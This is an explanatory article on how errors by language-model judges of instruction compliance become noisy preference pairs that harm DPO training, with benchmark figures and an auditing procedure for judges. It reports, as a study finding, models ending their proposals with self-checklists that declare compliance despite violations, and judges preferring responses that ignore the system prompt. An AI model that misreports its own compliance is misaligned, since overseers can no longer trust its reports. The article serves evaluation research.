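# Label Noise in Model-Judged Instruction Compliance and Preference Losses That Tolerate It

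## From a judge's verdict to a training signal

Label noise is error in the labels a model learns from. It has become a practical concern for developers who want language models to follow instructions more closely. Having people check every response is slow and expensive, so developers ask a second language model, the judge, whether a response did what its instruction required. They turn the judge's verdicts into preference pairs, which are two responses to the same instruction, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. They then train the first model to favour the preferred response. Judges make mistakes, so some pairs label the worse response as preferred. Researchers either try to get better labels from judges or change the loss (the quantity that training reduces) so that bad pairs do less harm.

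An example from *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a set of human-labelled responses for testing judges, shows where the mistakes enter. The instruction asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter e. A small open model responded: "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." The response reads well, but three words in the second sentence contain the letter e.

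### Checklists and compliance labels

An instruction usually contains several constraints, meaning requirements that a reader can check separately. The developer, or more often a language model, writes each constraint as a yes/no question, and the questions form a checklist. Here the checklist has three questions: does the text have exactly two sentences, does it avoid the letter e, and is it grammatical with valid words?

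*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits 500 instructions into 2,250 such questions. Its three expert annotators agreed with one another more when they answered these questions than when they gave each response a single mark from 1 to 5. With a single mark, each annotator must decide how much to deduct for a partial failure, and the checklist removes most of that freedom. Near misses count as failures. If an instruction asks for ten one-sentence reviews and one runs to two sentences, the answer to that item is "no".

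Errors can enter before a judge reads any response, because the checklist itself may be wrong. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IF-CRITIC*, trained a model to write checklists, inspected 1,000 of them by hand, and found 97.5% entirely correct. A checklist can also leave out something important. In early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), models trained on checklist scores sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer, so the developers added an item to every checklist asking whether the response addressed the request directly and suited its context.

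The judge then receives the instruction, the response and the checklist, and returns a compliance label for each constraint. The prompt in *ACE-RL* (2025) tells the judge to analyse the response against each item, to justify its verdict by pointing to specific passages, and to finish with "Fully Met", "Partially Met" or "Not Met". The IF-CRITIC judge writes a short explanation and then a 1 or a 0. Human annotators labelled the pond-and-fox response yes, no, yes. Suppose that a judge overlooks the letter e and answers yes to all three. (This lapse is an illustration, not a result from MCJudgeBench.)

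A one-line program can search for a letter, so no judge needs to make that mistake. Code can also check required keywords, word counts, capitalisation and the structure of a JSON file. *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes how IFEval, a benchmark made up entirely of such constraints, scores responses automatically. Many training pipelines combine programs with judges, although this can weaken the exact check. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models*, the judge scores each item from 0 to 100, and where a program also applies, the pipeline averages the judge's score with the program's 0 or 100. If the program found the letter e and the judge missed it completely, the response would score 50 on that item.

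Code is also only as reliable as its author, which is often a language model. The pipeline in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) has a model write a checking function for each constraint, along with six test cases. It accepts the function if it runs and exceeds 80% accuracy on those cases, so five correct out of six is enough. Even so, a program's errors are easier to find and repair than a judge's. Constraints on tone, content, audience or faithfulness to a source are a harder problem because nobody can write an exact test for them, and judge noise mainly concerns these constraints.

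### Two error rates

A judge can make two kinds of error, and each needs its own measure. Recall on followed constraints, s, is the share of truly followed constraints that the judge marks as followed. Recall on violated constraints, t, is the share of truly violated constraints that it marks as violated. Missing the letter e lowers t, while wrongly calling the fox sentence ungrammatical would lower s. Researchers often call these rates sensitivity and specificity, but which is which depends on whether they treat compliance or violation as the "positive" class.

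A single accuracy figure mixes s and t in proportions set by the test data. If a share q of the constraints in a test set is truly followed, then

accuracy = q·s + (1 − q)·t.

Models follow most of their constraints, so q is usually high and a judge's accuracy depends mostly on s. Of the 653 human labels that Lee and colleagues collected for MCJudgeBench, 555 are "yes". A judge that always answered "yes" would have t = 0 but still score 85% on these labels, the same as a judge with s = t = 0.85, which would catch most violations. The always-"yes" judge would be useless for training because it would give every response full marks and never rank one above another.

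Real judges show the same effect in a milder form. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compared two judges on 1,000 labelled examples, 83 of which were violations. The judge with 90% accuracy missed 36 violations, while the judge with 85% accuracy missed 20 but raised more false alarms. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by the average of s and t, or equivalently by s + t − 1, because neither depends on how common violations are.

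The quantity s + t − 1 also describes what happens to a response's score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the expected share that a judge marks as correct when the true share is θ. In the present notation it is

(s + t − 1)·θ + (1 − t).

With s = 0.9 and t = 0.7, as in their worked example, a true share of 0.5 appears on average as 0.6 and a true share of 0.9 as 0.84, so weak responses look better than they are and strong ones look worse. The expected gap between two responses is the true gap multiplied by s + t − 1, here 0.6, provided that s and t are the same for both. A figure that combines s and t does not show the direction of the errors, so *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators to publish both rates alongside it.

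### From labels to pairs

The usual score for a response is the share of its constraints that the judge marks as followed. If j_k is 1 when constraint k carries the mark "followed" and 0 otherwise, a response with n constraints scores

r = (j_1 + … + j_n) / n.

The pond-and-fox response should score 2/3, but the judge's error raises its score to 3/3. The developer needs other responses to the same instruction to form pairs, so the table adds three invented ones with their true labels.

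| Response | Two sentences | No letter e | Grammatical | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| B: "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops by a tall oak." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/3 |
| C: "Sunlight glows on a still pond." | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| D: "Pond fox still glow" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

One way to form pairs is to prefer the response with the higher score. Developers often also require a minimum gap between the scores. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes pairing the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest and keeping the helpfulness pairs in which the top score exceeded 6 and the gap was at least 2 points. Its judge scored overall helpfulness instead of a checklist. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* weights each item by importance, keeps the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on at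 least one item, and labels the response with the higher weighted score as preferred. Applied to the true labels in the table, the plain score rule ranks B first, A and C tied for second, and D last.

The stricter alternative is to form a pair only when one response does at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one, a relation economists call Pareto dominance. This rule drops the pair of A and D, because D obeys the ban on the letter e and A does not. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the strict rule because ranking by score can place a response above one that does better on a particular constraint.

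Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) state the objection more generally in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*. When each response wins on different criteria, the checklist alone does not determine a winner, and weighting the criteria equally is an additional assumption. They also tested whether judges can apply the strict rule themselves. They gave six open-weight models the exact result on every criterion and told them to withhold a verdict when the criteria conflicted. Without reasoning, the models still named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. With reasoning, the three models tested broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. A few lines of code can do the comparison without error, so a developer has little reason to ask a judge for more than the labels.

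The strict rule settles conflicts between constraints but does not protect against wrong labels. If the judge overlooks the letter e in A, both rules produce the same five pairs. A and B now tie, which removes the pair that ranked B above A, the only one that taught the model to avoid the letter. It is replaced by a pair that ranks A above C, although the two responses actually follow equally many constraints. A also ranks above D, and in both of A's pairs the preferred response contains the banned letter while the rejected one does not.

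### From pairs to a loss

A pair records which response won but not by how much, so training needs an assumption that connects wins to quality. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response y to an instruction x a hidden reward r(x, y) and sets the probability that y₁ wins against y₂ at

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

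The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. The model thus already allows for the worse response sometimes being preferred, mostly when the two are similar in quality. A judge that cannot detect a forbidden letter makes a different kind of error, which may not become rarer as the true gap in quality widens.

Before 2023 the common procedure was to train a separate reward model on the pairs and then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward of the language model's responses, with a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the known solution of the penalised problem:

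π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here π_ref is the reference model, π* is the best attainable model, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is hard to compute, but it depends only on the instruction. Both responses in a pair answer the same instruction, so the term cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. What remains, with the model in training π_θ in place of π*, is the margin

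m = β [log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))],

where y_w is the response labelled preferred and y_l the one labelled rejected. The DPO loss for the pair is **−log σ(m)**, and training lowers it by pushing m up.

The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m), so each pair raises the log-probability of its preferred response and lowers that of its rejected response in proportion to σ(−m). This weight is close to 1 when the model strongly disagrees with the label and close to 0 when it already agrees. If the labels are correct, the weight sensibly focuses training on the pairs the model gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the language model degenerate.

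The same weighting harms the model when a pair is reversed, meaning that its label contradicts the true order. If the model favours the truly better response by a margin M, a correct label gives m = M and a weight of σ(−M). A reversed label gives m = −M and a weight of σ(M), which is e^M times the weight of a correct label.

| M | Weight if the label is correct | Weight if the label is reversed | Ratio |
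|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 148 |

Suppose the judge misses the letter e in A and also marks B as ungrammatical. A now scores 3/3 and B 2/3, so the pair is reversed under either rule. At the start of training, the model equals the reference model, every margin is zero, and all pairs have the same weight. Later, the model may learn from correctly labelled pairs to avoid forbidden letters, and M for A and B may climb to 3. A correctly labelled pair at that margin has almost no weight left, while the reversed pair has about twenty times as much. The bad label therefore does the most harm when the model is confidently right. The loss can't distinguish a mislabelled pair from one the model has yet to learn, because both have a low margin.

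### Random error, systematic error and ambiguity

Wrong labels do more damage when they share a pattern than when they are random. Random error is the variation in a judge's verdicts when nothing relevant has changed. MCJudgeBench measures it by running a judge on the same response five times with random sampling and counting the constraints whose label changes. Across a large set of pairs, random mistakes partly cancel. Repeating the question also steadies the verdict, which is why *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* averages 25 scores per item. But a steady verdict can still be wrong. If a judge detects the letter e in only three runs out of ten, a majority vote over many runs will almost always miss it.

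That persistent miss is a systematic error, one that recurs on the same sort of case. In IF-CRITIC, Wen and colleagues name two well-known examples, low recall in detecting errors and weak counting, and use Python scripts to correct the judge on length constraints. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, may be another. Researchers had found it in overall scores and head-to-head comparisons, and *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether it persists when judges give yes/no verdicts on separate criteria. Systematic errors are more dangerous in training because the bad pairs are wrong in the same way. A model trained on thousands of pairs from a judge that misses forbidden letters can learn that such bans do not matter.

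Whether an error is random or systematic depends partly on the pipeline. MCJudgeBench separately counts the labels that change when someone rewords the judge's prompt or makes a harmless change to the response. These label changes look random across many wordings, but a developer who uses one wording for a whole dataset gets that wording's mistakes every time.

An ambiguous instruction does not determine a correct label. In one InFoBench item, the judge must decide whether a hotel questionnaire is "helpful" to guests, and Qin and colleagues concede that people struggle to agree on what that means. The letter-e instruction is also ambiguous, because if a response opens with the line "Here are two sentences:", it is unclear whether the ban covers that line. Code gives an exact answer only after someone has chosen an interpretation. IFEval's strict check would fail the response, whereas its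 loose check also tries versions without the first or last line and accepts the response if any version passes.

Careful human labelling does not remove all doubt either. For IF-RewardBench, Wen and colleagues discarded instructions with ambiguous constraints, labelled the responses by hand and applied the strict pairing rule. Two annotators then reviewed every resulting pair, and only 71.2% remained. The reviewers looked especially for pairs where both responses broke a constraint but the rejected one broke it less badly, a difference that yes/no labels cannot express. They also removed pairs whose responses differed greatly in other respects, such as writing quality.

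Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, count both incorrect and ambiguous pairs as noisy, and assume that noise randomly reverses each true preference with the same fixed probability. This assumption suits random error well but poorly describes a judge that consistently makes mistakes on only certain constraints. When an instruction is truly ambiguous, there may also be no correct order to reverse.

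## How often judges disagree with people

In benchmarks from 2026, the best judges recognise followed constraints almost as well as people do but miss more violations. Many open models that are cheap to run as judges miss most violations. Researchers measure this by comparing a judge's compliance labels with those of human annotators. High agreement can mislead, because models follow most of their constraints and a judge that mostly answers "followed" will often agree with people by chance.

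### Measuring agreement

Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for chance. Let P_o be the share of constraints on which two labellers agree, and P_e the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Then

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Suppose a model followed 850 of 1,000 constraints and its judge has s = 0.95 and t = 0.65. These rates are illustrative, and the table gives the expected counts.

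| | Judge: followed | Judge: violated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly followed | 807.5 | 42.5 | 850 |
| Truly violated | 52.5 | 97.5 | 150 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

The judge is right about 905 of the 1,000 constraints, so agreement is 90.5%. Chance alone would give 0.85 × 0.86 + 0.15 × 0.14 = 0.752, so κ is (0.905 − 0.752) / (1 − 0.752), or about 0.62. The judge marks 86% of the constraints as followed, and the true figure is 85%. These totals are close because the judge's false alarms nearly cancel its misses, so a developer who checked only the pass rate would find almost nothing wrong, even though the judge missed more than a third of the violations.

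Researchers often describe κ in words. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) uses a customary scale on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". These labels can mislead because κ also depends on how common violations are. If the model in the example had followed 97% of its constraints, the same judge would reach 94.1% agreement but a κ of only 0.37. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026), a study of language models that revise research proposals over several turns, reports an extreme case. A judge and simple programs agreed on 96.3% of 2,981 checks of numerical constraints, yet κ was 0.16, because the programs flagged only 0.5% of the cases and the judge 3.9%.

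Correlation, another common measure, can be high even when a judge is consistently harsher than people. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that scores every answer 0.3 points lower than people do. Its scores could correlate with human scores at 0.95 while κ stayed at 0.45. That judge would still rank responses correctly, but it would mark many constraints as failed that people consider met.

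The F1 score measures performance on one class of label at a time. For violations it is

F1 = 2 × (violations correctly marked) / (constraints the judge marked as violated + constraints truly violated).

The judge in the example scores 195/290, or 0.67, on violated constraints and 0.94 on followed ones. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the scores for each class, here 0.81, so the rare violations count as much as the many followed constraints.

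### Missed violations

IF-RewardBench is the largest comparison of judges with labels made only by people or programs. Wen and colleagues collected 6,011 responses to 842 instructions from 16 language models. Checking scripts supplied the labels where an instruction's source included them. Otherwise, two annotators judged each response independently, and an inspector re-examined every disagreement. The models followed 74.6% of the constraints. A separate group of annotators labelled the responses again to provide a human score for comparison with the judges' scores.

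| Labeller | F1, followed | F1, violated | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.801 | 0.151 | 0.094 |

All the labellers judge followed constraints fairly well, and they differ almost entirely on violations. The F1 scores and the 74.6% base rate imply an s of about 0.95 and a t of about 0.60 for Gemini-3-Pro. For people they imply nearly the same s and a t of about 0.68, and for Llama-3.3-70B a t of only 0.25. These are rough estimates, because the calculation pools all constraints, while Wen and colleagues computed F1 separately for each example. But they show that the judge in the worked example, with a t of 0.65, would rank among the better ones.

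The last column shows how well the judge's scores rank several responses to the same instruction, measured by Kendall's τ_b. This statistic adjusts for ties and is 1 when every pair is in the right order, 0 when the order is no better than random and −1 when it is fully reversed. Gemini-3-Pro trails people by 0.063 on violated constraints but by 0.146 on ranking. Modest label errors can therefore cause larger errors in the ranking of responses, which preference training uses.

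Wen and colleagues also checked whether better judges pick better responses. For each of 300 new instructions, each judge chose the best of eight responses using its own compliance labels. The responses that Gemini-3-Flash chose followed 85.1% of their constraints, and those that Qwen-2.5-7B chose followed 80.7%. This difference is smaller than the gap in error detection might suggest. A judge's errors also matter less when choosing one response than when training on thousands of its labels.

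Older tests can no longer show such differences. LLMBar (Zeng and colleagues, 2023) contains 419 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other subtly departs from it. Wen and colleagues found its adversarial pairs close to saturation for newer judges. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, and the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 both chose correctly 88.1% of the time, and Gemini-3-Flash did so 88.7% of the time. When the same three models ranked responses on IF-RewardBench without a checklist, their correlations were 0.133, 0.288 and 0.513, respectively.

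MCJudgeBench is much smaller, with 653 labels on responses to 141 instructions, but its labels separate full compliance ("yes") from "partial" and "no". Three annotators all labelled the same tenth of the instructions and agreed closely, with pairwise κ between 0.81 and 0.93. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges, four of them both with and without extended reasoning before the answer. The table shows a selection, and its last two columns give the share of a judge's labels that changed over five runs and when its prompt was reworded.

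| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Changed on resampling | Changed on rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" (arithmetic) | 0.850 | 0.306 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 0.858 | 0.598 | 6.6% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, no reasoning | 0.855 | 0.518 | 7.4% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no reasoning | 0.853 | 0.529 | 24.2% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 0.848 | 0.603 | 14.1% | 7.2% |
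| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 0.828 | 0.637 | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 0.822 | 0.585 | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.770 | 0.441 | 35.4% | 10.5% |

Across all eleven set-ups, accuracy ran from 0.770 to 0.858, and only three set-ups were more accurate than always answering "yes". Macro-F1 is a fairer measure. Always answering "yes" would score 0.306, far below the worst judge's 0.441. The judges do find some of the 98 constraints that the responses broke wholly or partly, but they also mark down some of the 555 followed ones, so their accuracy doesn't reflect this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best macro-F1 but was less accurate than always answering "yes".

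Small differences in macro-F1 are unreliable because the benchmark has only 65 constraints labelled "no" and 33 labelled "partial". If a judge recognised 65% of the "no" constraints, the 95% margin of error would be about ±12 percentage points.

### Which constraints are hard to judge

Wen and colleagues found that judges do better on numerical and format constraints, which have explicit standards, than on style and "situation" constraints, such as a required role or social setting. Style and situation also showed the widest gap between judges and people. Judges coped better with constraints that stood alone or simply applied together than with chains of dependent steps or conditions that select between alternatives. They did worse as instructions gained constraints, once conversations reached four turns, and when stronger models had written the responses. The last result matters for training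 because a model's violations will become subtler as it improves, so a judge that was good enough at the start may not remain so.

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on difficult cases. It started with 20,685 constraints from existing benchmarks, all written or verified by people. Four judges first checked each response against its whole checklist, and *RubricEval* discarded every constraint on which all four agreed. The judges then reconsidered the disputed constraints one by one. Those on which they now agreed formed an "easy" set of 2,034. For the rest, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' explanations and gave their own verdicts. The cases on which both models agreed formed a "hard" set of 1,452, and the others were excluded.

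On the easy set, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy (the average of s and t) of 84.4%. On the hard set it scored 56.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing. The best scores on the hard set were 84.8% from o3 and 83.0% from Gemini-3-Pro.

Only about a sixth of the original constraints were kept, and they were kept because judges had disagreed about them, so these figures don't estimate how often judges err on ordinary responses. The labels also favour o3, since a case could enter the hard set only if its label matched o3's verdict as arbiter. When two people checked 160 of the labels, they agreed with 85.0% of them, at a κ of 0.70. A judge that always gave the human answer would have scored only 85% on that sample, so differences near the top of the ranking mean little. The large gap between the two sets is better evidence, and it suggests that errors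 cluster on a minority of constraints instead of spreading evenly.

Pan and colleagues list format structure among the constraint types their judges were weak on, along with persona, topic scope, general quality and task completion. The format result seems to contradict IF-RewardBench, but the way the constraints were selected probably explains much of the difference. A missing bullet point is easy to see, so the four judges would have agreed about it and the constraint would have dropped out, leaving the unusual layouts. Judges also have individual weaknesses. GPT-4o was right on only 61.3% of constraints about the order of items, compared with 94.7% for the open model gpt-oss-120b.

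About a fifth of the IF-RewardBench instructions that have a system prompt (standing orders from the developer of an application) take their constraints from a benchmark in which the user's request often conflicts with those orders. The system prompt should take precedence, but when asked which of two responses was better overall, most judges preferred the one that obeyed the user. Their rank correlations on these cases were well below zero (−0.57 for GLM-4.6 and −0.47 for DeepSeek-V3.2). Preference pairs from such a judge would teach a model to ignore its system prompt.

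### Disagreement about severity

A judge may notice a fault and treat it as minor. In MCJudgeBench, judges recognised "yes" far more reliably than "no", and they were by far the least reliable on "partial". Lee and colleagues report that most judges labelled a true "partial" as "yes" more often than as "partial". This leniency remains when a developer reduces the three labels to two.

The gap can be much larger. Kruthof gave seven language models research briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget cap or a minimum sample size. In some conversations, a scripted user then pressed the model to make its proposal more novel or to add components. Judges and people marked each constraint in the final proposal as satisfied, stretched or violated. GPT-5.4 judged the proposals by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Claude Opus 4.6, which is from the same model family as Sonnet, judged the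 rest.

People and the judge both labelled 486 constraints. People marked 27 of them as violated, and the judge marked none. The judge labelled 21 of those 27 "satisfied" and the other 6 "stretched", so leniency about severity explains only a small part of the disagreement. If only "violated" counts as a failure, t on these constraints is zero. If "stretched" also counts, the judge catches 6 of the 27, or 22%. Over all 486 constraints, people found fault with 61 and the judge with 26.

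The judge's overall mark for each proposal was no more sensitive. People found at least one violation in 30 of 109 proposals, and the judge gave only 5 of these 30 a mark that signals a clear violation. It cleared 77 of the 79 proposals in which people found no violation.

Part of the gap may arise because the judge and the human raters read different text. The models usually ended their proposals with a checklist declaring them compliant. Kruthof removed the checklist before showing proposals to the raters, but the judge saw it. The checklists gave no useful evidence of compliance. When one listed a constraint that the judge had found violated, the model had nearly always marked it as met and never flagged a problem. A developer can avoid this influence by removing such self-assessments before the judge sees the response.

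The wording of the judge's prompt also shifts the line between a minor and a serious fault. Claude Opus 4.6 considered some proposals made under pressure less than fully compliant, and it marked about 9% of those as clear violations. With a more sceptical prompt, tried on proposals from five models, the share was 87%. A prompt that asks for yes/no labels needs to state which minor faults count as failures, and the people who check the judge need the same rule.

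### Asking the judge differently

A judge's error rate depends on how it is questioned, and the best-supported way to lower it is to use a checklist. Wen and colleagues compared rankings based on checklist compliance labels with rankings from overall comparisons, in which the judge picked the better of two responses and a chess-style rating system turned the results into an order. With the checklist, the correlation rose for every general-purpose model tested both ways, from 0.513 to 0.572 for Gemini-3-Flash, from 0.270 to 0.422 for GLM-4.6, and from 0.054 to 0.238 for Llama-3.3-70B. Reward models trained specifically to compare responses did worse, with none exceeding 0.2. The checklist's advantage may be smaller in practice, because people had corrected every checklist in IF-RewardBench, while most pipelines use model-written checklists without correction.

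It is less clear whether the judge should check all constraints together or one at a time. In RubricEval, GPT-4.1 with reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 82.2% when it judged each constraint in a separate call and 70.4% when it judged the whole checklist at once. Qwen2.5-32B scored 77.4% and 69.9%. However, GPT-4.1 was one of the four judges whose one-by-one verdicts defined the easy labels, which partly explains its higher accuracy with separate calls. The comparison for Qwen2.5-32B is less biased but still not neutral, because the benchmark keeps only constraints on which whole-checklist verdicts had conflicted. Wen and colleagues chose a single call for IF-RewardBench, saying that it costs less and suits reasoning models better. With five constraints per response, separate calls require five times as many requests, so a developer has reason to test both methods before paying for separate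 calls.

Letting the judge reason usually helps. When Wen and colleagues switched reasoning off, GLM-4.6's ranking correlation fell from 0.422 to 0.284. In MCJudgeBench, reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four judges tested with and without it, but it made Claude Haiku 4.5 less stable. Haiku's accuracy and macro-F1 improved slightly, while the share of its labels that changed on resampling rose from 2.9% to 14.1%. Without reasoning, Haiku was the most stable judge but still had a lower macro-F1 than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

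A majority vote over several runs of the same judge removes some of this variation. For GLM-4.6, the ranking correlation rose from 0.422 with one run to 0.460 with three and 0.484 with five, and more runs did not improve it further. For Qwen-3-32B, it rose only from 0.285 to 0.298. Even GLM-4.6's improvement closes less than a fifth of its gap to the human score. Voting does not remove the rest of its error, which is consistent with that error being systematic.

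Changing the layout of a judge's prompt has no consistent effect on the accuracy of its labels. When Lee and colleagues reordered the constraints, reformatted them or moved sections of the prompt, right labels usually became wrong about as often as wrong labels became right. For several commercial judges, constraints on faithfulness to a source text were among the most sensitive to these changes. Changing the judge matters more. Pan and colleagues report that, on one set of responses, GPT-5.1 marked 55% of constraints as satisfied and GPT-4o marked 80%.

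### Auditing a judge

Published error rates do not transfer reliably to a new pipeline, because the constraints, responses and prompt all differ, so a developer needs to estimate s and t on the pipeline's own data. The sample should come from responses that will form training pairs, and the judge should use the same prompt, checklist format and model version as in production. The developer should count constraints that a program can check separately, because including them would overstate the judge's accuracy on the constraints that only it can decide.

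Two people then label each sampled constraint independently and without seeing the judge's verdict, because someone who knows the verdict was "followed" will look less hard for a fault. Kruthof, whose procedure is a useful example, sampled proposals from every language model and experimental condition, hid the model, the condition and all automated scores from the raters, and collected three labels for each constraint.

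Where the two labels differ, a third person decides, after discussion if necessary. For IF-RewardBench, the inspectors also rechecked about a third of the responses on which both annotators had agreed, because two people can overlook the same fault. It is sensible to let annotators mark a constraint "ambiguous" when reasonable people read it differently, and to report the number of such constraints instead of forcing them into s or t. The developer should record κ between the annotators before anyone resolves the disagreements, since it shows how clear the task was.

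A random sample contains few violations, so developers may prefer to sample separately from the constraints that the judge marked as followed and those it marked as violated. This guarantees enough cases of each kind, but the counts need reweighting. Suppose, again for illustration, that the judge has issued 10,000 labels and people check 300 from each group.

| Judge's label | All labels | Checked | Truly followed | Truly violated |
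|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 8,600 | 300 | 282 | 18 |
| Violated | 1,400 | 300 | 91 | 209 |

The raw counts must be weighted before estimating t, because each checked label in the top row stands for 8,600/300, or about 29, labels in the full set, while each one in the bottom row stands for fewer than 5. After weighting, the judge caught about 975 violations and missed 516, so t = 975 / (975 + 516), or 0.65. The raw counts, with 209 of 227 violations caught, give 0.92, which is far too high. The same weighting raises s from 0.76 to 0.95.

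Checking more labels marked "followed" than "violated" would also measure t more precisely for the same work. All the missed violations are in the large "followed" group, and the sample has only 18 of them, so one more or less moves the estimate noticeably. By the standard approximation, the even split gives a 95% margin of about ±10 points on t. Checking 500 labels marked "followed" and 100 marked "violated" reduces it to about ±8.

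Without stratification, the margin depends on the number n of true violations in the sample:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(t(1 − t)/n).

With t = 0.65 and 100 violations, the margin of error is about ±9 points. That is precise enough to distinguish a good judge from a useless one, but not a t of 0.60 from one of 0.68, the estimated gap between Gemini-3-Pro and people. A margin of ±5 points requires about 350 violations. If models violate 15% of their constraints, about 2,300 constraints must be labelled twice each.

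Results for single types of constraint are even less certain. With 15 violations of one type, the margin is about ±24 points, so a developer who suspects that the judge cannot assess tone has to deliberately sample tone constraints. The true margins are wider than the formula gives, because several constraints share one response and a judge that misreads the response may get them all wrong. Resampling whole instructions instead of individual constraints gives a more accurate interval. A developer can choose between two judges by running both on the same constraints and looking at the cases where they differ.

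### Errors in the human labels

Human labels contain errors too, which is a serious objection to comparing judges with people. The two annotators of IF-RewardBench at first agreed on 92% of the constraints, with a κ of 0.67. After annotators cross-checked the labels, agreement rose to 95% and κ to 0.87, but these figures don't measure independent agreement because the annotators could see the earlier judgments and the reasons for them. Han and colleagues found an average κ of 0.80 between people who checked answers to factual questions against a reference answer, which compliance judgments lack. In one of Kruthof's sets of 55 proposals, three raters who had read the same instructions found 31, 46 and 86 violations.

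Such errors can make a judge look considerably worse than it is. The judge from the first example has s = 0.95 and t = 0.65, while the human rates implied by IF-RewardBench are roughly s = 0.95 and t = 0.68. If 85% of constraints are truly followed and the errors are independent, the judge will appear to catch only 47% of the violations that people report. Even a perfect judge would appear to catch only 71%, because the other 29% are false alarms by people.

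Agreement with a single annotator can also overestimate t, because a judge and a human annotator may both overlook faults deep in a long response and wrongly agree that the constraints were followed. Since the error can go in either direction, such agreement is a poor estimate of t, and the objection does not show that judges are better than they seem.

Independent labels from several people reduce the problem. Kruthof used the median of three, so a constraint counted as violated only if at least two raters said so. One unusually strict rater could not have produced the 27 violations the judge missed. A human baseline also helps if it comes from people who did not produce the reference labels. If the judge disagrees with those labels no more often than these people do, the labels cannot measure any further improvement in the judge.

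After the blind labelling, a developer can also show the adjudicator the judge's explanation, in case it contains something that the people missed. This review should include some constraints on which the judge and the people agreed. If adjudicators reconsider only the disagreements, any label they change will change in the judge's favour, so the judge's score can only go up, and they will never find a mistake that the judge and the people share. For constraints with an exact test, such as a word limit or a forbidden letter, a developer can also use a program to measure how often the annotators are wrong. Their error rate on tone or persona, which a program can't check, is probably at least as high.

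## How verdict errors become wrongly ordered pairs

A judge can have a much lower error rate on labels than on the pairs it orders. The illustrative judge from the previous section, with s = 0.95 and t = 0.65, is right about 87.5% of labels when models follow three quarters of their constraints, yet about 28% of the pairs it orders are bad. Most of these are spurious, meaning the judge ranked one response above another although both comply equally well, and the few others are reversed, with the worse response ranked first. The exact figures depend on the assumed rates and hold only if the judge's errors on different labels are independent.

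### One constraint

Suppose that one response follows a constraint and the other violates it. The judge orders them correctly only if it labels both correctly, and reverses them only if it labels both wrongly. If it makes one mistake, both responses get the same label and the pair drops out as a tie. The probabilities are

right = st

reversed = (1 − s)(1 − t)

tied = s(1 − t) + (1 − s)t.

When one response complies and the other doesn't, this judge orders the pair correctly 61.75% of the time, reverses it 1.75% of the time and ties it 36.5% of the time. The correct rate minus the reversed rate is s + t − 1, the same factor by which label errors shrink the expected gap between two scores.

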